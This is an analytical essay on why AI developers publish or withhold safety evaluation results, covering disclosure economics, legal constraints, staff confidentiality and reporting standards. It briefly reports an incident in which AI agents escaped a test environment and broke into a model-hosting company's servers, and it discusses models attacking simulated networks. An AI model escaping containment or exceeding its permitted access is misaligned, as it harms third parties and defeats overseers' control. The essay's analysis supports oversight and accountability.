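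Companies may also stay silent about their environmental impact because disclosure could hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even those with less harmful brands, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer with a fairly efficient model might likewise prefer that nobody discuss AI's energy use. AI developers have largely gone quiet on emissions, and a shared reluctance explains silence across an industry better than one company hiding a bad score does.

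The interviews are weak evidence because ten people can't represent the industry, and they poorly covered small organisations and most regions outside Europe and North America. We also learn more from them about bias and emissions than about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### What serious tests cost

Some of the reasons Reuel and colleagues heard were practical. One non-profit developer lacked the research staff for social-impact tests. An interviewee at a company said that good tests don't exist for most of these subjects and that designing new ones takes a lot of time.

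Dangerous-capability tests need computing power as well as staff. Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones could together have used up to a billion tokens, and somebody first had to build the simulated network. Testing also takes time before a release. SecureBio needs access to a nearly finished model before its public release, and had GPT-5.5 for only a week. A developer competing closely with others can wait longer or accept a shallower test.

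Running a safety test is only part of the expense of publishing its result. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) point out that much of what drug makers spend on certifying a new drug goes to disclosing its quality rather than learning it. An AI developer that already has a score may still have to pay for independent validation and for staff to remove dangerous details from the report. Free tests therefore won't persuade a company to publish if it already tests but finds publication too expensive.

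A test also stops distinguishing between models once most of them can pass it, and harder questions have to come from scarcer experts. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the cost of replacing such questions rises ever more steeply as models improve, and that private test makers will invest too little because most of the benefit goes to other people. A test maker that captured a quarter of the benefit, for example, would stop spending when another dollar would still bring society four dollars' worth. They assume the steep rise in costs rather than measure it, although they cite data on more than a thousand professionals to show that this kind of expertise commands a premium.

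### Rivals and safety hoarding

Competitors can also learn from a dangerous-capability result how far a company has got. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a hazard. If it issues a warning, outsiders can defend themselves, for instance by patching software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and bring forward its own next training run. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses most from this, so the most advanced laboratories in Ding's model are the most likely to stay silent, unlike in the unravelling argument, where the best companies disclose first.

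In Ding's analysis, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory will warn only when the protection outweighs the extra risk from a faster race.

There is little direct evidence that rivals react this way to safety warnings. Ding acknowledges that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 altered OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement also included capability scores, so rivals didn't have to infer much from the warning. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a laboratory can respond quickly to news of progress, but the news was about mathematics and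 wasn't a safety warning.

Some critics suspect companies of safety hoarding, which means keeping useful safety research private for commercial advantage. A company might want to sell the safest product, or it might not want to help competitors fix their models. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues found that makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. In AI, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or show its Gemini models in a bad light.

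Still, a lot of safety research probably goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing it up takes time, many results are minor, and some methods would also make models more capable. The leading companies have published valuable safety work, including Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise its own answers against written principles. It is hard to show from outside that a company is hoarding its best safety methods, but a company that does so may be safer than its silence suggests.

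### Results as publicity

The worked model assumes that a higher score always helps sales, but for dangerous capabilities the reverse is often true. A model that can break into a corporate network is dangerous, but it is probably also very good at programming. Leicht therefore argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming capability results serve as advertising for developers. Developers can promote these results through what they put in system cards and whom they allow to test. Evaluators are also tempted to promote them, because they attract attention. A headline about something a model "could" do attracts almost as much attention when the model does it 1% of the time as when it does it 50% of the time.

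Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of this when he called its presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's later announcement that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level in Astra could be read the same way. But both announcements were also useful warnings, and a result can be true even if publishing it benefits the company commercially. Leicht describes an incentive but doesn't measure how often it determines what a company publishes.

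One way to work out why a company stays silent is to compare the kinds of results it does release. A company may publish many results that make its product look capable, such as high hacking scores, but few that make it look bad, such as a high rate of failing to refuse harmful requests. In that case, concern about publicity is a plausible reason for the silence.

### Why large developers gain more

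Much of the cost of testing does not depend on the size of the company. If a full set of evaluations costs $2 million, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on testing, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend 10%. Reuel and colleagues warn that heavier reporting requirements could fall hardest on small developers and on organisations in the Global South.

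Small developers also lose less by staying silent. Suppose that only 1% of frontier developers have no results, compared with 81% of small ones. By the table above, buyers would pay a silent frontier developer 9 and a silent small one 47. With a score of 50, a frontier developer would therefore gain 41 by publishing and a small one only 3. The percentages are invented, but the gap seems realistic, since journalists and officials ask where a famous model's system card is and seldom ask about an obscure one. Also, only a model near the frontier can produce the sort of result that makes news.

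A company's size doesn't fully explain its silence. xAI and Mistral are prominent companies with the lowest grade in the AI Safety Index, while Cohere does better on social-impact reporting than most of its larger competitors. A large developer also has more to lose from bad press or from alerting a rival. Publishing once also leads people to expect further results. Dranove and Jin mention sellers who withhold a good result because they fear having to disclose a worse one later.

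### Where the theory does not fit

In the basic model, a company either publishes its exact score or says nothing. AI developers have many options in between, such as reporting only some tests or describing a result vaguely. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. A developer's statement that its model stays below a danger threshold is roughly a pass/fail result. Readers learn something from it, but not whether the model passed comfortably or narrowly.

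The theory also assumes that buyers can verify results, which they often can't do for AI safety. Outsiders usually lack the evidence to check a score, and the company itself may not know how dangerous its model is if its tests didn't bring out the model's full capabilities. A good score helps a company less when buyers doubt it, so the company has less reason to publish it.

The assumption that buyers pay for safety fits the AI market worst. A business that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether the model leaks customer data or insults people, but much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a biological weapon, because nearly all of that harm would fall on others. If buyers in the worked example paid only a fifth as much for each point of safety, a disclosure cost of 10 would keep every company on the scale silent.

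## Checking the reasons given for secrecy

Publishing a test score may do almost no harm, while publishing the full logs of the same test could reveal a training technique or a working cyberattack. A good reason for withholding the logs may therefore not justify withholding the score, the method or the decision that followed.

### Trade secrets and competitive intelligence

In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Parts of an evaluation can qualify. Logs may show how a model works through a problem, which a rival could use to train its own model. A detailed account of elicitation may reveal unpublished tools. Before a release, competitors can infer that a model is nearly ready just from learning that a test is under way.

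The argument for secrecy is much weaker for scores once the model is on sale, because a rival can buy access and run the test itself. A rival can't reproduce a pre-mitigation score, since customers can't switch off the safeguards, but it would learn little from a percentage beyond how far the company has got. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) also treats timing as important. It sorts the information that the British and American institutes might give their foreign counterparts by how proprietary it is and how much it could help someone misuse a model. It recommends sharing evaluation standards by default, deciding case by case on detailed methods and on results after a model's release, and normally holding back results before release.

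A company with a sound claim to secrecy should be able to tell a trusted outsider which fact a competitor would learn and how the competitor could use it. The claim fails if the company has already used the same fact in its marketing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes part of this test law. It lets frontier developers redact their published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers that do so must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing, and an investigator could later check whether the redaction was justified.

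Another remedy is to show the confidential evidence to an outside evaluator who can protect it. In February 2026 METR described its own precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", for each unreleased model. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it produces. METR even treats confirming that it has no access to a model as a possible slip, because people could work out by elimination which models it does have. Such precautions make it harder for a company to argue that nobody outside can safely see the evidence, but they don't remove the risk of a leak. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets too widely.

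### Information that would help an attacker

Some test results are dangerous to publish, regardless of their effect on a company's sales. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers may have to work out how to get that help from it, and a malicious reader could copy their technique. Test logs may contain a usable exploit or a corrected laboratory procedure. Thurnherr adds that leaked results could point attackers to approaches they hadn't considered promising, and that an estimate of a model's potential for misuse could give someone a reason to steal the model.

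These dangers come mostly from publishing the method and the evidence. AISI's report on Mythos Preview's attack on The Last Ones gave the number of steps, the token budget and the success rate, none of which helps anyone break into a real network. A score can occasionally be hazardous if it relates to a very narrow task, such as one difficult step in making a pathogen, but the company can then report a broader category. Disclosing a decision to add a safeguard or delay a release is almost never hazardous.

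An expert can check a claim of this kind by asking what the material would let a capable attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise. If the same instructions are in a textbook, withholding them achieves little. SB 53 similarly excludes from "catastrophic risk" any model output that is already public in substantially similar form. The answer may change over time. An exploit for one piece of software becomes much less dangerous once users have installed a fix, so the company can name a date or event after which it will publish. But a technique for removing the safeguards from an open-weight model may stay dangerous for as long as people have copies of the model.

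Publishing the score and giving the logs to a government institute or a few vetted experts is usually enough, though it can still leave people dissatisfied. After OpenAI disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models in July 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked the company for the logs. OpenAI answered his questions and pointed to a technical presentation and to outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because it did not include the logs. Raw logs of a real intrusion could well contain details that help attackers, which is a reason to edit them or show them to investigators in private, but not to keep every extract secret.

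### Test questions that leak

A test loses value when its questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer half of a test's 300 questions without having seen them before. If 60 questions leak and the model memorises their answers, it gets all 60 right, plus half of the remaining 240. Its score rises from 50% to 60% with no improvement in ability.

A model that has trained on a test's questions can look more or less dangerous than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers make it look more dangerous. On a test of refusals, training on the exact prompts makes it look safer, although it may still comply with the same requests when they are worded slightly differently.

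The risk of a leak is a good reason to withhold unused questions, their answers and the logs that reproduce them. It doesn't justify withholding the score or the decision based on it. It also justifies withholding little of the method, since a company can state how many questions there were, who wrote them and how it marked the answers without publishing the questions or answers. Evaluators can check for a leak by writing new questions of the same difficulty. A model that had memorised the leaked answers, but could otherwise answer only half the questions, would get 100% on the leaked questions and about 50% on the new ones.

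Test makers can also publish a sample. If the owner of the 300 questions released 20 and stopped counting them towards scores, readers could judge the difficulty and the other 280 would remain usable. The owner could publish the whole set after replacing it, although good replacements grow more expensive as models improve. Meanwhile, an outside evaluator could inspect the full test in confidence. Keeping the test secret also prevents anyone else from spotting a badly worded question or a wrong answer in the marking scheme.

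### Liability

A company may fear that somebody will use its safety results against it in court. If a model helps a criminal, for example, the victims' lawyers could use an earlier test to argue that the company foresaw the danger and released the model anyway. Publication makes such a lawsuit more likely because it shows potential claimants what to look for.

Keeping a bad test result secret protects a company less than it seems to. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including unpublished test results. A bad result that the company kept secret may then look worse than one it disclosed, because the company knew of the danger and warned nobody. Sending the result through a lawyer doesn't hide it either. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts.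 A company can best avoid having a damaging result by not testing at all, which is the worst outcome for everyone else.

A company has the strongest case for keeping its lawyers' advice private. It also has some reason to withhold internal arguments about whether to launch, because staff may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their messages. Withholding the test score and the final decision is harder to justify. A company weakens its case if it publishes a test's results when they are reassuring and raises legal objections only when a later result is bad.

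Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of sharing results without excusing companies for harm they cause. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments added that exemption and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 also exempts some reports to the state from public-records requests, including those on the risks of models that companies use internally. That exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents.

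Aviation has a stronger form of protection. Under US law, people who sue for damages after a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but they can still prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could protect a report that a company shares with an official investigator. If the rule also covered the facts in the report, companies could keep evidence out of court by reporting it.

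### Duties to investors

Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company have long been listed on the stock market, and newer AI developers are following them. A bad safety result could lower a listed developer's share price, and an impressive capability result could raise it. Directors may therefore say they have to think of their investors before publishing either kind of result.

The law gives developers more reason to be careful about how they publish than to stay silent. American securities law doesn't require a listed company to reveal everything investors would like to know, but it forbids statements that mislead by omission. A developer that advertises its model as safe while withholding an important test result that indicates otherwise may be taking a bigger legal risk than one that publishes the result alongside the claim. EU law goes further by requiring listed companies to publish price-sensitive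 information that directly concerns them as soon as possible, with limited grounds for delay.

Selective disclosure is a more serious concern. A listed American company that gives important unpublished information to investors or analysts must generally give it to the public too. The rule doesn't cover disclosure to an evaluator who has agreed to keep the information confidential, so it doesn't prevent outside testing. The company can make the evaluator promise not to trade on what it learns, then publish the result to everyone at once.

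A company preparing to list its shares faces extra limits on statements that might promote them. US rules make an exception for factual business information that the company already regularly releases to people such as customers. This gives a developer that has published system cards for years a good argument for continuing, but not for suddenly publishing a glowing safety report just before a share sale. A company that cites these limits should be able to say which rule applies and when it stops applying.

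OpenAI is less able than most companies to cite shareholders' interests as a reason for secrecy. It made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure as a public benefit corporation. The one that the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers most important requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. If withholding a test result counts as such a decision, which is debatable, directors may not withhold one because publishing it would probably lower the share price.

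### Exchanges between rivals

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on or exchange with each other. It gives a company almost no reason to withhold a safety report from the public, because publishing one requires no agreement with a rival. A public announcement may create legal problems if it signals future prices or launch dates, but a safety report rarely needs to mention either.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, courts usually treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without weighing their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An exchange of safety results would normally fall under the rule of reason but could still be unlawful. ProMarket points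 out that exchanging information can violate section 1 even if nobody fixes a price. It applies this argument to Project Glasswing, a coalition whose members share information, and sees a further risk in their excluding others from critical data and best practices.

The EU's test is in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is anticompetitive, the authorities don't need to prove an effect. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

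- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It imposes only the restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit.
- It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors help them assess exchanges of information, using factors such as how commercially sensitive, recent and detailed the information is. The guidelines are general and don't set out rules for AI safety tests.

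American companies lost some guidance when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, complains about the withdrawal and gives the benchmarking of AI performance as an example of work that previously fell within recognised safe harbours. When the agencies sought comments on new guidance in spring 2026, several groups asked for clearer protection. The Mercatus Center proposed that the agencies normally judge coordination on safety testing under the rule of reason, with safe harbours where appropriate.

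These groups have an interest in lighter regulation, but the uncertainty does seem to affect what companies do. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect rivals copying their models' outputs. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share, which restricted their cooperation but did not prevent it.

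*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, suggests judging an information exchange by whether the information is strategic or routine, historical or timely, and aggregated or specific to one company. ITIF wants the agencies to presume that an exchange is lawful if the information is routine, old enough and suitably aggregated. As a first step, it would restore a safe harbour that the agencies created for healthcare in 1996. Under that rule, a third party had to manage the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%.

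That would do little for the most urgent safety results. Three leading developers are too few to meet a requirement for data from five companies, and a warning about an unreleased model is useful because it is recent and specific. A safe harbour for AI would work better if it listed the permitted subjects, such as a failed safeguard or a newly discovered method of attack, and excluded prices, customers and launch plans. A government institute could pass on the warnings so that the companies didn't have to deal with each other directly.

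Of the four things a company might share, the decision is the most sensitive under antitrust law. If one developer tells another that a test revealed a danger, both can still decide separately what to do. But if they agree to delay their models, they are agreeing on when to bring products to market, and Lawfare warns that antitrust law might condemn this even if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. A company that says antitrust law prevents it from sharing should therefore be able to describe the exchange it has in mind and the legal advice it received. It can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

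### Confidentiality duties on staff

Companies can use any of these reasons to justify confidentiality terms in employment contracts, which limit what the people who run the tests may tell anyone else. Staff do need to keep some secrets, since leaking model designs to a competitor could do serious damage. But a broad confidentiality clause can also cover a safety result that the company has no good reason to hide. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, told the US Senate that companies must share their test results, and attached the letter to the testimony.

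The issue came up again in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

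*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company called the dismissals a response to a breach of trust but gave no details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

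The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruiting and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that the dismissals were making current staff afraid to speak.

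Later that month, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) described a letter in which Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

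Disappearing messages make a leak harder to rule out, but they don't prove there was one. The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. An independent investigator could compare the surviving messages with OpenAI's written rules and with what it had authorised staff to tell METR. Either way, employees at any company will find it easier to work with evaluators if they have written permission that states what they can share.

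Whistleblower law would protect only some of the people in this position. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to prevent those disclosures by contract. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but the final version does not. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Disclosing a misleading bias score would probably not be protected.

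SB 53 protects disclosures only if they go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California's general whistleblower law still applies, including to staff whom SB 53 doesn't cover.

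Federal whistleblower protection specific to AI is still only a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that was still in committee in June 2026, would protect workers who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. That directive also covers contractors, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

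The table gives the narrowest restriction that would meet each of the reasons for secrecy.

| Reason | Narrowest restriction |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Redact the specific fact, explain the redaction, and show the full version to an evaluator bound by confidentiality |
| Help to attackers | Publish the score and decision, and limit dangerous methods and logs to vetted experts while the danger lasts |
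| Leaked test questions | Keep questions in current use private, and publish a sample that no longer counts |
| Liability | Withhold legal advice, but publish the result and the decision |
| Duties to investors | Delay only as long as a named rule requires, then publish to everyone at once |
| Competition law | Leave prices, customers and launch plans out of exchanges with rivals |
| Staff confidentiality | List in writing what staff may tell named evaluators, and exempt reports to the authorities |

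## Deciding what a report contains and who receives it

A company that agrees to share its results can still share very little. In 2024 Meta summed up its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, in one sentence, which said it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when a model helps them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on.

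### What a usable report contains

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They refined its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns a full point for meeting a criterion and half a point for giving the minimum. The information has to be in the report itself, not in somebody else's paper. Most of the criteria would suit tests of hacking or other dangerous abilities just as well.

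A report should say which version of the model the testers used, whether it matches the released one, and which safeguards were on. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results from before and after adding safeguards, because a company can use the two together to decide what to do next. If a model has no dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests, even an open-weight release is probably safe. If it has no dangerous abilities but complies with dangerous requests, it may be harmless for now, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses dangerous requests, it may be safe to offer through the company's own servers, provided nobody can steal or retrain it. If it has dangerous abilities and complies, it isn't ready for release in any form.

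They illustrated this with four models from 2024. As a substitute for a pre-mitigation test, they used multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 complied with only 10–15% of the unsafe requests and GPT-4o with about half, but the two would have looked equally risky on knowledge scores alone, because both got 70–75% of the chemistry right.

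Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates matter even when a model can't help anyone make a weapon, because they show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model, which may be able to help. For a frontier developer, this is a good reply to the objection that one good argument for safety should be enough, but it is weaker for a small company that is years behind.

Readers of an evaluation report need to know which prompts and tools the testers used, how much time and computing power they spent, and how they counted attempts. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts scores 10% if the score is the share of attempts that succeed. Given ten attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which matters because an attacker can usually try again.

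*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

A report that leaves out human scores can hide how well a model performs relative to experts. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) adds the scores of human experts and finds that the model was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the others. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

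A test's format can also affect whether a report shows a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one right answer per question, which suggested that o3 was no better. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

A company should say what result would have changed its conclusion and show that it set this threshold before the test, for example by filing it with a government institute. McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to say whether a test can show that a danger exists or only rule it out. In one of their invented examples, novices score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower clearly lacks expert laboratory skills, but a higher score only means that the company should test further.

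*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much context they disclosed, using a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Scores also varied within companies, with Google DeepMind's four documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

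A developer that runs a test in five ways can publish the most reassuring result, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether the published score is the most worrying one they obtained under any conditions. They also want developers to report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the conclusion. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the company can show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

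### How far current reports fall short

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria they tallied, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None included a sample question, fully described elicitation, or specified what result would have overturned its conclusion.

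Good practice was mostly scattered across the companies' reports. OpenAI's best-documented test met at least part of 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but didn't show any of them, even in redacted form, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or just recall.

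*Evaluation Cards* covers many more results in much less depth. It draws on Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository that records the settings for each test run and whether the developer or an outsider ran it. Its 2026 analysis covers about 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the entries. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied the settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did.

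A shared format also makes it easier to notice when two results with the same label come from different tests. Such checks are rarely possible now, because only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Many of these benchmarks test mathematics or programming, so the figures describe AI evaluation in general, not just safety reports.

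### When the results don't support the claim

A complete report can still reach a conclusion that its results don't justify. In May 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman went through the leading companies' most recent model reports (Anthropic's was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since Claude 4 had only just come out) and described several such cases:

- OpenAI said its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats. Yet o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report and had nearly reached the ceiling on the other. OpenAI did not explain how it got from these scores to its conclusion.
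- Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. It scored 24% on part of a research-engineering test, but METR had previously got 51% out of the model's predecessor. Anthropic said that differences in infrastructure made the scores hard to compare.
- Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. It didn't say what score would reach that level.
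- Meta had earlier concluded from low scores that its models were unlikely to change cyberattacks much. Other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, and one score rose from 5% to 100%.

xAI wasn't running dangerous-capability evaluations at all. Stein-Perlman admitted to picking out bad examples, so the list doesn't tell us how common the problem was. But it includes all the main American developers, and weak elicitation or a missing threshold explains most of it.

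The leading companies now rely less on the claim that their models are harmless without safeguards, and OpenAI came close to claiming the opposite when it announced Astra. Some cyber testing has also become easier to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a system card that lists the hacking tools the model had, compares its scores with other models', and includes tests on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards fill a gap that Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025, when outsiders mostly tested models with safeguards on.

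Researchers have also begun to measure uplift directly instead of inferring it from a model's own test scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test and those with only the internet scored 5%, but the models made no clear difference on a test with long written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in a real laboratory. The researchers registered their design before participants started and disclosed that two funders, including the industry's Frontier Model Forum, had seats on the advisory board but no authority over the study.

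It is less clear whether companies have become better at saying in advance what evidence would change their conclusions. Reed and colleagues graded reports published before STREAM, so their grades can't show whether the standard has had any effect.

### Replacing "no meaningful uplift" with a result

Suppose a company runs a small trial of its own. It could publish the phrase "no meaningful uplift", or it could publish this invented paragraph:

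> We tested the release version of the model with its filters off and its refusal training removed. Forty people with no laboratory experience had eight hours each to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. We randomly assigned 20 to use the model and the internet, and 20 to use only the internet. Two biologists marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. Twelve people succeeded with the model and five without it, a difference of 35 percentage points (95% interval: 6 to 64). Before the trial, we told a government institute that we would add safeguards if the difference was 30 points or more. A university team ran the trial and we paid for it. We removed the names of two reagents and left out a pilot with six people.

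Readers can check the interval themselves. The success rates are 60% and 25%, and the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.146

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 29 points on either side of 35. Each extra detail lets a reader conclude more:

| What the company publishes | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| "No meaningful uplift" | The company considers the risk acceptable |
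| An increase of 35 points | Novices did much better with the model, but it may have been luck |
| 12 of 20 with the model, 5 of 20 without | The model probably helped, by anything from a little to a great deal |
| The same, with a threshold of 30 points set beforehand | The result reached the company's own trigger, so it should add safeguards or explain why not |
| The same, with the safeguards described | This is what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, and ordinary customers may get much less help |

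A small trial can also make a model look safer than it is. If ten people had succeeded with the model instead of twelve, the success rate would still have doubled, from 25% to 50%. But the interval would have run from −4 to 54 points, and the company could truthfully have written "no statistically significant uplift". To show that uplift is small, a company needs the top of the interval to be below its threshold, which takes a larger trial. With success rates like these, narrowing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 165 people in each group.

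The company should also decide beforehand how to apply the threshold, because otherwise it can pick the more convenient reading once it has the result. The invented result crosses the threshold if the company uses the central estimate of 35 points, but not if the whole interval must be above 30.

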